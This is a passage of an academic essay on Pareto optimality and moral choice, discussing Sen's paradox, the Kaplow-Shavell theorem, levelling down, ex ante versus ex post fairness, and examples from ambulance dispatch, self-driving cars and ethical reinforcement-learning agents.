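Under the new score, C does better than M on fairness, so M no longer dominates it and C returns to the front. (If the service measured the gap between long-run averages instead, M would also score 0 and would still dominate C.) Adding a fairness objective has a similar benefit in other problems. *Fair Division Minimizing Inequality* (2018) proves that in some problems of dividing goods, no Pareto-efficient division minimises a certain index of inequality. If equality is added as an objective and the number of possible divisions is finite, at least one of the most equal divisions is always on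 the front.

But A is still on the front too, because no other policy reaches ten patients in the first village. The planner could add scores for rights, respect and overall moral goodness, and give A the lowest mark on each, without removing it. Apart from breaking exact ties, a new objective can only add policies to the front, so it can bring good policies back but almost never removes bad ones. The longer list of objectives also gives no rule for choosing C over A.

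A more ambitious version of the defence includes moral concern in each person's own score. *Economics cannot isolate itself from political theory* (2017) allows people's preferences to depend on any information about the state of society, which could include how others are doing. If everyone in both villages cared enough about equality to prefer C to A, then C would dominate A on those preferences. But A would return to the Pareto front if even one resident of the first village still preferred it, whether for selfish reasons or because he enjoyed the second village's misfortune.

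Lengthening the list is not enough to exclude A. The planner could set a minimum, such as requiring that each village can expect at least three timely arrivals in any month. A, B and M would fail, leaving C and D, and C dominates D. The minimum would exclude A on moral grounds, but the planner could not derive the figure of three from the Pareto test. The planner could also replace the vector with a single score for overall moral goodness. A policy would then be Pareto-optimal exactly when it was morally best, but only because the planner had already ranked every policy morally.

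### How weights distribute risk in automated driving

Whoever chooses a policy from the Pareto front has to settle the trade-offs between objectives, and may not notice that these trade-offs are moral. Wang's example is a self-driving car. Its planning software repeatedly scores possible paths using a weighted sum of terms for safety, comfort, progress, energy use and staying in the centre of the lane, then picks the path with the best score. Engineers set the weights by running test scenarios, and much of the research looks for weights that make the planner reliable in a wide range of conditions. Wang notes that nobody claims these weights express a defensible view of how to distribute risk.

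A modest change in the weights given to different objectives can change what a car does. Deschamps and colleagues describe a car approaching a speed bump. On speed, cost saving and comfort, braking scores (−0.4, 0.4, 2.1) and accelerating scores (5, −0.2, −1), so neither dominates the other. For a passenger with a bad back who is in no hurry, they use weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, which give braking an overall score of 1 and accelerating 0. With weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, braking would score 0.67 and accelerating 1.12, so the car would speed up. None of the three scores reflects the danger to pedestrians.

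Including safety does not settle how the car should share out the risk. Suppose a car is about to overtake a cyclist. In this invented example, staying in the centre of the lane injures an average of one passenger and four cyclists per ten million manoeuvres, while moving a metre towards the oncoming traffic injures two passengers and one cyclist. Neither path dominates the other, because the first is safer for passengers and the second is safer for cyclists.

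Now suppose the planner's cost is the total number of expected injuries plus a weight $w$ for each metre away from the centre of the lane. Staying in the centre has a cost of 5, and moving over has a cost of $3+w$. With $w=1$, the car moves over. If test passengers complain that the car wanders, an engineer might raise $w$ to 3, which keeps the car in the centre. The engineer wanted a steadier ride, but the change also quadruples the risk to cyclists and halves the risk to passengers.

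In the liver allocation research that Wang describes, the analysts plotted the Pareto front and left the choice to policymakers. In the car, the weights determine which path it takes, and the people who bear the risk may never learn that there was a choice. If an injured cyclist asked why the car had passed so close, the fact that its path was Pareto-optimal would not answer her, because a path that gave her more room was also Pareto-optimal.

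## Whether a morally good policy must be Pareto-optimal

A Pareto-optimal policy can be morally bad, but every morally good policy might still be Pareto-optimal. If promises to waiting patients are strictly binding, D is the only permissible policy, even though C dominates it on the village scores. D is not a counterexample if promise-keeping also counts as an objective, because then no policy dominates it.

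If the list of objectives is complete and more of each is always better, then a dominated policy is worse than any policy that dominates it, so it can't be the best.

This makes the claim too easy to defend. Whatever policy someone favours, he can add an objective on which it does best, even an absurd one such as how often the ambulance takes the coast road. The claim is only worth disputing if its defenders fix the list in advance. Economists usually list the welfare of each person and nothing else. The weak Pareto principle then says that an option that is better for everyone is better overall. (It is weak because it does not cover cases in which some people gain and the rest stay as they are.)

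A policy can be permissible without being the best, so one might be permissible even if another dominates it on a list of everything that matters. But the usual excuse for doing less than the best, that the best would demand too much of the agent, doesn't apply here. That list includes the burdens on the agent, so choosing the dominant policy sacrifices nothing that matters. An agent who still chose the dominated policy would need some other excuse.

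*Equity and the Pareto Principle* asks whether people ought to make every available Pareto improvement, and points out that two improvements can be incompatible. If the service runs D and M is available, moving to C and moving to M are both Pareto improvements on the village scores, but the service cannot make both changes and so has no duty to. This does not justify staying with D, because either change would be better for both villages.

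### Sen's liberal paradox

Economists commonly judge what is better for people by what those people prefer. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, argued that the Pareto principle, read this way, conflicts with even a small amount of personal freedom. His example involves two men, whom the literature calls Prude and Lewd, and a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Either Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, or no one does.

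| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | no one reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | no one reads it |

Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) explains these preferences. Prude dislikes pornographic books but thinks reading this one himself is less dangerous than letting Lewd have it. Lewd would enjoy the book, but he would enjoy corrupting Prude even more.

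Suppose each man may decide what he himself reads, so his preference determines which option is better when two options differ only in whether he reads the book. Prude prefers that no one read it, so no one reading it is better than Prude reading it. Lewd prefers to read it, so Lewd reading it is better than no one reading it. But both men prefer that Prude read it rather than Lewd, so by the weak Pareto principle Prude reading it is better than Lewd reading it. As Econlib explains, these three rankings form a cycle. Every option is worse than one of the others, so none is best.

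Sen's theorem is more general than the example because it requires only that at least two people each have the final say over at least one pair of options. No rule for ranking options can guarantee this freedom, obey the weak Pareto principle and avoid cycles for every combination of preferences. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* describes the paradox as an inconsistency between freedom, the weak Pareto principle and the requirement that the rule work for all preferences.

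If each man decides for himself, Prude leaves the book alone and Lewd reads it, although both would prefer that Prude read it and Lewd did not. A policy of letting people choose their own reading can therefore lead to a result that both men like less than another option. If the policy is still right, a good policy need not be Pareto-optimal as judged by people's preferences.

One reply is that people can waive their rights. Prude could agree to read the book if Lewd agreed not to. Chang (2000), in *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian*, develops this idea and accepts the unusual consequence that the ranking of two options can depend on whether a third is available. Suppose Lewd cannot read the book's language and has no way to learn it. He then has nothing to offer, so Prude's right not to read is decisive, and no one reading the book ranks above Prude reading it. If Lewd can read it, Prude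 may waive his right in order to keep the book from Lewd, and the ranking reverses. Chang defends this dependence as part of taking waivable rights seriously.

But waivable rights only permit the two men to agree on an option they both prefer, and don't oblige them to do so. They might fail to make a deal because neither trusts the other, or because Prude would be ashamed to sign. Enforcing the deal would also be intrusive, since someone would have to check that Prude was really reading. If they make no deal and Lewd reads the book, the result is Pareto-dominated, but neither man has done anything wrong.

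Another reply is to ignore meddlesome preferences about what somebody else reads. Prude then cares only about not reading the book himself, so he is indifferent between Lewd reading it and nobody reading it. Lewd likes reading it best and is indifferent between Prude reading it and nobody reading it. On these narrower preferences, Lewd reading the book dominates both alternatives, so freedom and the Pareto test lead to the same outcome. Chang uses the name "liberal consequentialism" for a theory of this kind, which counts only people's personal preferences.

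This saves the Pareto principle only by restricting it to personal preferences. Both men still prefer, all things considered, that Prude read the book, but under the theory that shared preference doesn't count. The theory also needs a boundary between personal and meddlesome preferences, which is hard to draw when parents care about their children or neighbours care about noise.

There are good reasons, though, not to treat every shared preference as evidence that everyone would be better off. *Equity and the Pareto Principle* argues that people can want things that are trivial, malicious or bad for themselves, such as drinking a can of paint. Even someone who satisfies all his desires over a lifetime might have been better off with different ones. The essay accepts that people are the best judges of their own interests, but only as a general rule, and the rule is weaker when people agree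 on a policy only because they hold conflicting beliefs about what it will do.

One can also apply the Pareto principle to codes of rights instead of single outcomes. A code that lets everyone choose what to read might be better for all than a code that does not, even if it sometimes produces results that everyone involved would like to change. The policy would then be Pareto-optimal among codes, even though some of the outcomes it allows would not be Pareto-optimal.

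### Kaplow and Shavell's theorem

Sen's paradox requires people with particular preferences about each other. In *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle* (2001), the legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell prove that, given an assumption about continuity, a conflict with the Pareto principle arises whenever anything besides welfare counts. A method of assessment is welfarist if, within a given society, it ranks options solely by how well off each person is.

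Let $F(x)$ be the score the method gives to a state of the world $x$, and let $u_i(x)$ be the welfare of person $i$ in that state. The proof has four steps.

1. If $F$ is not welfarist, there are two states $x$ and $y$ in which each person is equally well off, so that $u_i(x)=u_i(y)$ for everyone, but $F(x)>F(y)$. Without such a pair, $F$ would depend on welfare alone.
2. Take some good that everyone wants more of, such as money. Let $y_\varepsilon$ be the same as $y$ except that each person has a small extra amount $\varepsilon$ of it. Everyone is better off in $y_\varepsilon$ than in $y$, and so also better off than in $x$.
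3. Assume that $F$ is continuous in this good, which means that a small enough change in the amount changes the score as little as one likes. For a small enough $\varepsilon$, then, $F(y_\varepsilon)$ is still below $F(x)$.
4. The method therefore ranks $x$ above $y_\varepsilon$, although everyone is better off in $y_\varepsilon$. This violates the weak Pareto principle.

The ambulance service can illustrate the proof if we treat each village's score as the welfare of everyone who lives there. Suppose a planner adds the two scores and gives a bonus of 0.5 to any policy that never breaks a promise. D never breaks one, so it gets 8.5. A policy that sometimes breaks promises and has the vector (4.1, 4.1) gets only 8.2. The planner therefore prefers D, although everyone would be better off under the other policy.

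The same planner ranks C above D, because C gets 10. He would need a bonus of more than 2 to prefer D. So someone can care about promises and still choose C over D. The theorem shows only that giving promises any independent weight conflicts with the Pareto principle in some case, perhaps one that never arises.

The many familiar principles Kaplow and Shavell have in mind include the ideas that rewards should depend on merit, that punishment should fit the crime and that fairness between similar taxpayers should affect tax policy. They mention these in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle* (2004), a later reply to critics with the same title as their original paper. They ask us to compare two legal regimes, where each person is equally well off under both, but punishments always fit the crime in one and never do in the other. Anyone who thinks punishment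 should fit the crime for its own sake will prefer the first regime, and the proof can start from that preference.

The theorem shows that the Pareto principle is incompatible with non-welfarist values, but not which to give up. Kaplow and Shavell keep the principle and reject those values. Someone more confident that promises matter can use the same proof to reject the principle. They could say that a promise gives a particular patient a claim on the service, and that a slight improvement in everyone's prospects does not cancel that claim.

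He has to say whose interests he is protecting if everyone would be better off under the other policy. This is hardest in what Kaplow and Shavell call the symmetric case, in which everyone is in the same position. There, a rule that lowers one person's welfare for the sake of fairness lowers everyone's. Chang replies that people in the symmetric case could unanimously waive their claims to fairness, and that real people are not in that case. The villagers could do something similar by agreeing in advance that an offer of help lapses when a more urgent call comes in. Turning back would then break no promise. But this holds only if they actually make the agreement, and it is not enough that they would benefit from it.

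### Disputes over the theorem's assumptions

Step 3 fails if $F$ is not continuous. Chang's simplest example uses fairness only to break ties. Suppose the planner ranks policies by total welfare and considers promises only when two policies have exactly the same total. He then prefers D to an otherwise equal policy that breaks promises, so his method isn't welfarist. But his method still obeys the Pareto principle, so he prefers the policy with (4.1, 4.1) to D. The score has to jump because even the smallest gain in welfare is enough to reverse the ranking.

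Chang also describes theories that give fairness much more weight. They start from the fairest option and allow a departure from it only if everyone prefers the change. The fairest option therefore ranks above any option that isn't better for everyone, however much total welfare the other option would produce. Chang quotes Kaplow and Shavell's objection, in *Notions of Fairness Versus the Pareto Principle* (2000), that the tiniest saving in administrative costs can then outweigh any amount of unfairness. Chang answers that this happens only when everyone prefers the saving and is therefore willing to waive the claim to fairness.

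His answer is convincing when the unfairness is that one person gets less than his due, since that person can give up his claim. It is less convincing for values that nobody has the authority to waive. For example, if punishing an innocent person is wrong whether or not he agrees to it, his consent to a small compensation payment does not settle whether the punishment is permissible.

Woo (2018), in *Kaplow–Shavell welfarism without continuity*, calls the continuity assumption problematic and rebuilds the theorem on a different assumption, proximity preservation. Woo defends it because it stops small errors from becoming large ones, which gives a planner who measures welfare imprecisely a reason to want it. But this reason concerns assessments made with imperfect information, and someone who believes that moral value itself can change abruptly need not accept that this reason applies to moral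 value.

In *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, a comment on the original article, Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003) accept the result for a single society in which people's utility functions are fixed, according to Kaplow and Shavell's reply. But social choice theorists usually also require a welfarist method to combine people's welfare in the same way whatever their utility functions are. Proving that a method is welfarist in this stronger sense takes further assumptions, such as transitivity (if one option ranks above a second and the second above a third, the first ranks above the third) and independence (the ranking of two options does not depend on information about others).

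This difference affects what the theorem rules out. Suppose two ambulance services each serve a pair of villages. In one pair, the second village paid for the ambulance, so a planner gives its welfare twice the weight of the first's. In the other pair, both villages paid, so he weights their welfare equally. Within each pair, he ranks policies only by the villagers' welfare, with positive weights, so he never violates the Pareto principle. Yet his method as a whole depends on who paid, which is not a fact about anyone's welfare.

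Kaplow and Shavell agree with Fleurbaey and colleagues on this but consider it irrelevant to their purpose. The principles they criticise compare policies within a society, for instance by whether punishments fit the crimes, rather than merely setting the weights for the whole society. This is a good reply for those principles, but the theorem still allows non-welfarist considerations to determine how much each person's welfare counts.

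### Equality and levelling down

Valuing equality can also seem to commit someone to Pareto-dominated policies. Derek Parfit described this problem, which he called the levelling down objection, in his 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?*. Suppose the better-off suffer a misfortune that makes them as badly off as everyone else. Inequality disappears, so someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself has to call the change an improvement in one way, although it is worse for some people and better for no one.

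In the ambulance example, D gives both villages four timely arrivals, so it is more equal than a policy with the vector (9.9, 9). But the other policy gives each village at least five more. The objection is that choosing D would be wrong, and also that nobody seems to have a reason to be glad of D's equality.

Larry Temkin, a philosopher who defends equality, accepts that levelling down is better in one respect. In *Inequality* (1993), he says that a world where only some people are blind is worse in some way than one where everybody is. He denies that we should therefore blind anyone, because "Equality is not all that matters." On this pluralist view, equality is one value among several, and the loss of welfare can outweigh the gain in equality every time.

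A formula shows that this position is consistent. Suppose a planner scores a policy by adding the village scores and subtracting $k$ times the gap between them:

$$f(\mathbf{v}) = v_1+v_2-k\,|v_1-v_2|.$$

If the better-off village gains one more timely arrival, the total and the gap both rise by 1, so the score changes by $1-k$. If the worse-off village gains one and remains worse off, the gap narrows by 1, so the score changes by $1+k$. When $0 \le k < 1$, both changes are positive, so the score is strictly increasing and a policy that maximizes it is never dominated.

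With $k=0.5$, C scores 10, D scores 8, and A and B score 6.5 each. C outranks A only because it is more equal, since A has the higher total. The policy with (9.9, 9) scores 18.45, far above D. But if $k$ were 2, the planner would rank C above a policy with (5, 6), which would score 9. He would give up one village's extra arrival for the sake of equality alone. An egalitarian can avoid this by limiting how much equality counts.

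The formula doesn't answer someone who thinks levelling down is not better in any respect. In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* (2000), Temkin replies by disputing the premise that an outcome cannot be worse in any way unless it is worse for somebody. If the worst sinners fared better than saints in the afterlife, many people would think this bad even if changing it would benefit no one. But this example helps egalitarians only if equality resembles giving people what they deserve, and Parfit's readers can value desert without valuing equality. They can also hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. This view favours the worse-off without valuing equality itself, so it implies that making the better-off worse off achieves nothing.

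Some apparent cases of levelling down aren't Pareto-dominated. If a large gap between the villages causes resentment or leaves the second village without political influence, reducing the gap makes people in the second village better off. If the planner overlooks this, he has measured their welfare too narrowly. The objection applies only when he has already counted all such benefits.

Children sometimes level down even when the loss is obvious. In *Children Discard a Resource to Avoid Inequity* (2012), Alex Shaw and Kristina Olson told children aged three to eight about two boys who would get erasers as a reward for cleaning their room. There were five erasers. After each boy had received two, the experimenter asked whether to give the last one to one of the boys or throw it away. Children aged six to eight preferred to throw it away. Counting only erasers, giving it to either boy would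 have been a Pareto improvement.

Shaw and Olson tested other explanations in further experiments. The children were not simply trying to avoid upsetting the boys, and they weren't just attracted to symmetry. They even discarded things they could have kept for themselves when keeping them would have created inequality.

This is evidence that not everyone finds the Pareto principle obvious, but it doesn't by itself show that the principle is false. People can behave in ways they should not, and we can't tell from the results whether the older children understood fairness better than the younger ones or followed a rule too rigidly. An eraser is also a small thing to waste, and a child who throws one away might not throw away the last dose of a medicine. The children may also have been reacting to favouritism, since giving the fifth eraser to one boy means choosing him over the other without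 a reason. If avoiding favouritism matters, the list of objectives should include it, and then discarding the eraser may not be dominated.

### When all the moral theories agree

The objectives can be moral theories instead of people. Under the weak Pareto principle, if every theory under consideration ranks one action above another, the overall ranking must do so too. This seems even harder to deny than the version about people, because it is unclear what could justify an action when every theory the decision-maker takes seriously ranks the alternative higher.

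Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, nevertheless describe a method that violates Pareto optimality. They start from a common way of combining moral theories. Each theory gives every action a score and has a credence, a number for how much support or confidence the theory has. The best action is the one with the highest average score, weighted by credence. Szabo and Modgil add that a theory may be more reliable about some actions than others in a given situation, so its credence should vary from one action to another.

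Their example is a firefighting robot in a burning hospital that can deal with only one of two rooms. The left room contains insulin that could save many diabetics if a military blockade continues, and the right room contains an unconscious patient. Under act utilitarianism, which evaluates each action by its consequences, saving the insulin scores 1 and saving the patient scores 0. Two-level utilitarianism follows established rules where they apply and calculates consequences where they do not. Under this theory, saving the patient scores 3 because of a rule about saving lives, while saving the insulin scores 4 by calculation, so both theories favour the insulin.

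The initial credences are 0.6 for act utilitarianism and 0.4 for the two-level theory. The robot has little computing power, so its predictions are unreliable. Szabo and Modgil multiply a theory's credence by 0.1 wherever it depends on such predictions, then rescale the credences for each action so that they add up to 1. For the insulin, both theories depend on predictions, so the credences fall to 0.06 and 0.04, which rescale back to 0.6 and 0.4. For the patient, only act utilitarianism depends on predictions, so its credence falls to 0.06 while that of the two-level theory stays at 0.4. After rescaling, they are about 0.13 and 0.87.

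| | Credence for insulin | Score for insulin | Credence for patient | Score for patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Weighted average | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

The robot therefore saves the patient, although both theories rank saving the insulin higher. Szabo and Modgil prove that a class of methods can produce this result. It requires one theory to score the less favoured action higher than another theory scores the more favoured one. Here the two-level theory scores saving the patient at 3, while act utilitarianism scores saving the insulin at only 1. If nearly all the credence for the patient is assigned to the two-level theory and nearly all the credence for the insulin to act utilitarianism, the averages approach 3 and 1, so the robot saves the patient.

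They compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. By their account, every department at the University of California, Berkeley admitted women at a higher rate than men, but the university as a whole admitted men at a higher rate, because women applied more often to departments that were hard to get into. In the robot's case, the theories correspond to the departments and the credences to the shares of applicants. Szabo and Modgil conclude that the violation is not a defect, and that the usual methods are limited because they ignore context.

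The comparison explains how the reversal happens but does not show that the robot chooses well. At Berkeley, the overall rates would mislead anyone trying to find out whether departments favoured men, and the departmental rates would be a better guide. By analogy, the theories' agreement would be a better guide than the weighted averages. If the robot used the same credences for both actions, the insulin's weighted average would be exactly 1 point higher whatever those credences were, because each theory scores it 1 point higher.

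The result also depends on each theory's zero point. Subtracting 3 from both of the two-level theory's scores leaves 1 for the insulin and 0 for the patient. The insulin still scores higher by the same amount, but the weighted averages are now 1 for the insulin and 0 for the patient, so the reversal disappears. If each theory had the same credence for both actions, such a change could not affect the choice. Since moral theories have no agreed common scale, a method whose verdict depends on their zero points needs a reason for choosing those points.

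Szabo and Modgil make a stronger case when they doubt the scores themselves. In their story, a more thorough analysis would have predicted that the blockade was likely to end soon, so the insulin was much less important than the robot thought. The two theories agree only because their scores rely on the same bad forecast. A robot that distrusts the forecast has good reason to save the patient, but it can do so by lowering both theories' scores for the insulin, without overruling a preference that the theories would share given the correct facts.

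## Fairness in expected results and in actual results

A value vector holds averages, so dominance between vectors is a comparison of expected results. Economists call such a comparison ex ante, and a comparison of actual results ex post. M dominates C ex ante, but M runs either A or B each month, so one village always ends the month far behind.

Suppose a planner judges results by how the worse-served village does. To keep the sums simple, suppose also that the figures for A, B and C are exact, so a month of A always brings ten timely arrivals to the first village and one to the second. The planner can score the average result, or score each month's result and average the scores.

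| | Lower of the two expected values | Average of each month's lower value |
|---|---|---|
| C | 5 | 5 |
| M | 5.5 | 1 |

### Averaging before or after scoring

Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning, where a program learns a policy from vectors of rewards, have a name for each procedure. Let $\mathbf{G}$ be the vector of total rewards from one run of the decision process, here one month, and let $f$ be the scalarisation. Then

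$$\text{SER}(\pi)=f\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathbf{G}]\big),\qquad \text{ESR}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[f(\mathbf{G})\big].$$

Scalarised expected returns (SER) are calculated by averaging the returns across runs and then scoring that average, whereas expected scalarised returns (ESR) are calculated by scoring each run first and then averaging the scores. Deschamps and colleagues recommend SER for optimising over many runs and ESR when every run has to go well.

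The two criteria agree whenever $f$ is a weighted sum, because $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}]=\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{G}]$. With a weight of 0.5 for each village, M scores 5.5 and C scores 5 under both criteria. A planner who uses a weighted sum therefore can't take into account that M serves the villages unequally every month.

With other functions the criteria can disagree, and ESR can then favour a policy off the Pareto front. Let $f$ be the lower of the two village scores plus a tenth of their sum, which is strictly increasing. M gets 6.6 under SER but 2.1 under ESR, while C gets 6 under both. The proof that maximising a strictly increasing function always selects a Pareto-optimal policy still holds, because it applies the function to the value vector. But a planner who cares about each month's result has no reason to discard C just because M dominates it.

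ESR also depends on the length of a run. If the service treats a year of twelve coin tosses as one run, good months partly make up for bad ones, and the worse-served village averages about 4.5 timely arrivals a month under M. M would score higher than C only if a run lasted more than four years. Choosing the length of a run means deciding how long a village may have to wait for good months to offset bad ones, and later good months don't help patients who have already died.

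### Training agents on single episodes

Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, tested how the choice affects trained agents. They used Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources and meets harmless and hostile creatures. An episode is one play of the game, which ends when the agent dies or time runs out. They set three rules: don't kill harmless creatures, don't harvest more than eight units of wood in an episode, and don't kill hostile creatures from more than five tiles away. They intended obeying each rule to lower the agent's score, but the rule about hostile creatures hardly lowered it, since even agents trained without that rule almost never broke it.

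They compared four training methods. The first subtracts a fixed penalty for each violation, and in some versions also ends the episode after one or several violations. The second maximises a weighted sum of the game score and the penalties. The third, the Lagrangian method, adjusts the penalty during training to keep the average number of violations per episode within a limit. The fourth maximises ESR with a function that counts the game score almost in full if the agent stays within a limit on violations in that episode, and hardly at all if it exceeds the limit.

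If the budget is one violation and the game score is 34, this function scores an episode at about 34 with no violations, 33 with one and −2 with two. An agent that alternated between none and two would average one violation per episode, so it would score about 33 under SER, but about 16 under ESR.

Under ESR the best action depends on how many violations the agent has already committed, so Singh and colleagues let it observe its running totals. As a control, they gave some of the weighted-sum agents the same information. The study used 183 training runs of a billion steps each, three per setting. They then tested all the agents under the same conditions and counted every violation.

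On average results, the methods were indistinguishable. Agents trained without any rule scored about 37 and killed a harmless creature in 95% of episodes. Whichever method Singh and colleagues used, bringing killings close to zero lowered the score to about 31 or 32. The differences appeared in individual episodes, as in these results for agents with similar scores:

| Training method | Average game score | Episodes with more than one killing | Average killings in the worst tenth of episodes |
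|---|---|---|---|
| ESR, budget of one per episode | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Lagrangian, average limit of 0.5 | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Weighted sum | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The control agents did no better than other weighted-sum agents, which suggests that the training objective, rather than the extra information, made the difference. On the wood rule, the ESR agents committed more than one violation in 10% of episodes, compared with 55% for Lagrangian agents with a similar score. Singh and colleagues consider this a weaker test, partly because the ESR agents had little incentive to use their budget, and one training run also failed.

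The paper calls the comparison with the weighted sum generous to the weighted sum, because its agents had the higher score. But agents in this game score higher by breaking the rule more often, and the weighted-sum agents broke it, on average, almost twice as often as the ESR agents. That probably explains part of their worse record in bad episodes. The Lagrangian agents are a better comparison because they broke the rule about as often, on average, as the ESR agents, and on the killing rule the two differed only slightly. All the results also come from a single game.

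It is less clear why spreading violations evenly across episodes would be morally better. Singh and colleagues argue that good conduct in one episode does not undo harm in another. But it doesn't undo harm in the same episode either, and if two creatures die, it makes little difference to them whether they die in the same episode. Concentration matters more when the same people suffer repeatedly, as the neglected village does in a month of M, or when each further violation does more damage than the last, as when someone fells the last trees in a forest.

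### Equal chances and past chances

Looking only at actual results can miss a kind of fairness. Suppose two patients, A and B, are in equal need and call at the same moment, but the ambulance can reach only one of them. The dispatcher can send it to A or toss a coin. A patient scores 1 if the ambulance comes and 0 if it doesn't. One patient gets no ambulance under either policy, so the average of the lower score is 0 for both. The lower of the two patients' expected scores is 0 without the coin toss and 0.5 with it, because the toss gives each patient an equal chance.

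In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond used a case of this kind against John Harsanyi, who had argued that a rational planner maximises a weighted sum of people's utilities. A planner who cares equally about both patients doesn't mind which of them gets the ambulance, so by the usual principles of rational choice he shouldn't mind whether a coin decides. Diamond thought the coin was fairer because it gives the second patient a chance. He accepted that a person choosing for himself may look only at final results, but held that a society also has reason to care about how it reaches them.

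Harsanyi replied in 1975 that people who decide for others should be at least as rational as people who decide for themselves. He accepted that lotteries can be useful, for instance to stop officials from favouring their friends, but saw no further value in them.

*Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve, 2012) distinguishes two similar positions, using terms from David Wasserman. On the "prophylactic" view, equal chances are fair because they prevent favouritism. On the "distributive" view, each person receives an equal share of something valuable, namely a chance. The chance does not improve the health of someone who loses, but he still had a fair chance.

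In 1989, the economist Mark Machina gave an example that raises the question of whether such past chances should still count. A mother has two children, Abigail and Benjamin, and one treat that she cannot divide. She would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either of them outright. Benjamin loses the toss and asks for another, arguing that she still has the treat and has told him that she prefers tossing a coin to giving it to Abigail. If she considered only the chances from now on, she would have to agree, and toss again after every result. Machina expects her to answer that Benjamin has had his chance.

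Fleurbaey (2010), in *Assessing risky social situations*, notes that several critics have objected that ex ante equality seems to recommend a new coin toss every time. He also reports Epstein and Segal's (1992) reply that decisions can depend on the past, so a planner who has equalised chances at the relevant time need not do so again.

The mother's answer is good if she would have given Benjamin the treat had he won. But there has to be some limit on which past chances count. Otherwise the service could tell the residents of the second village that they once had an equal chance of being born in the first.

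A planner can value equal chances without choosing M. The two patients cannot share an ambulance, but the villages can get equal service under C. Suppose the planner averages SER and ESR, using the lower score as $f$ in both. Tossing a coin for the two patients would then score 0.25, while sending the ambulance straight to one of them would score 0. C would score 5 and M 3.25. The equal weighting is arbitrary, but the example shows that a planner can consistently care about both chances and results.

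### Choosing as one would with full information

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue that a planner should sometimes reject the option with the best prospects for everyone. They therefore reject the ex ante Pareto principle, which requires choosing an option if it gives every person a higher expected utility than any alternative does. In their example, two ten-year-olds, Adam and Bill, will go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, gives both of them one of two medicines. The first medicine leaves each boy with a considerable visual impairment (utility 0.8). The second leaves one boy with perfect sight (utility 1) and the other with a severe impairment (utility 0.65), and each boy is equally likely to get perfect sight. The second medicine gives each boy an expected utility of 0.825, so the ex ante Pareto principle requires Teresa to choose it.

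Suppose Teresa cares enough about the worse-off that she would choose the equal medicine if she knew which boy the gamble would favour, whether Adam or Bill. She therefore already knows what she would choose with full information, and Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue that it would be irrational to choose anything else. A guardian for either boy would accept the gamble, but only because he does not know who will lose. A fully informed guardian of the losing boy would object.

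In the same way, a planner who prefers C to both A and B should prefer C to M, since M always results in A or B. But this argument supports C only for a planner who already gives priority to the worse-off. A planner who adds the village scores gives A and B 11 each and C 10, so by the same principle he should choose M.

The principle also does not apply when full information could lead to different choices. If only Adam needed treatment, Teresa would choose the gamble if she knew he would win and the safer medicine if she knew he would lose. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve do not object to following his expected interest in that case. They also accept that if the distributive view is correct, a full description of the result must include the fact that the loser had a fair chance. Teresa might then choose the gamble for Adam and Bill after all.

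One objection is that Teresa would be rejecting a gamble that Adam and Bill would both want, at least if they were adults who knew the odds. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve answer that following a poorly informed preference may not promote a person's autonomy, and that the medicine is Teresa's to give, so neither of them has a right to decide how she uses it. The point about ownership is weaker for a public ambulance service, because the villagers own the service in a way that Adam and Bill do not own Teresa's medicine. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve also say that someone appointed to serve people's expected interests may have good reason to do what those people all prefer.

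Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue that public health officials act partly as agents for individuals but are also responsible for how health is distributed. In 2009 the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended against routine mammograms for women in their forties, because it judged that the expected harms to each woman modestly outweighed the expected benefits. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue that, because the Task Force's members are also responsible for distribution, they have to give special weight to the women whom undiagnosed cancer leaves worst off.

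### Agreement for opposite reasons

Adam's and Bill's guardians agree about the odds. When people disagree about them, the ex ante Pareto principle faces another objection that does not depend on caring about equality. People may prefer the same option only because differences in their beliefs offset differences in their values. Mongin (2015) calls this spurious unanimity in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*.

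His example is a poor country with old traditions considering a bridge to a modern, fast-growing neighbour. Some of its people want foreign goods and techniques to replace the old way of life, and they expect the bridge to bring this about. The others want the old way of life to continue, and they expect the bridge to add only a little convenience. Everyone favours the bridge, but one group will be disappointed. *Philippe Mongin*, a memorial article, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident of winning.

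In a simple example, plan 1 leads to result $x$ if it rains and result $y$ if it stays dry, and plan 2 does the reverse. Ann values $x$ at 1 and $y$ at 0, and thinks the probability of rain is 0.8. Ben values $x$ at 0 and $y$ at 1, and thinks the probability is 0.2. Each of them expects 0.8 from plan 1 and 0.2 from plan 2, so plan 1 dominates ex ante. If they agreed on some probability $p$ instead, plan 1 would be worth $p$ to Ann and $1-p$ to Ben, and plan 2 would be worth $1-p$ to Ann and $p$ to Ben, so neither plan would dominate the other for any $p$.

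Mongin concludes that spurious unanimity gives a planner no reason to choose the option everyone prefers. In his view, a preference alone is not a reason for the planner, and people's underlying reasons conflict. He considers respecting unanimous preferences only when people also agree about the relevant probabilities and values, but finds this remedy unconvincing because even a unanimous belief can mislead.

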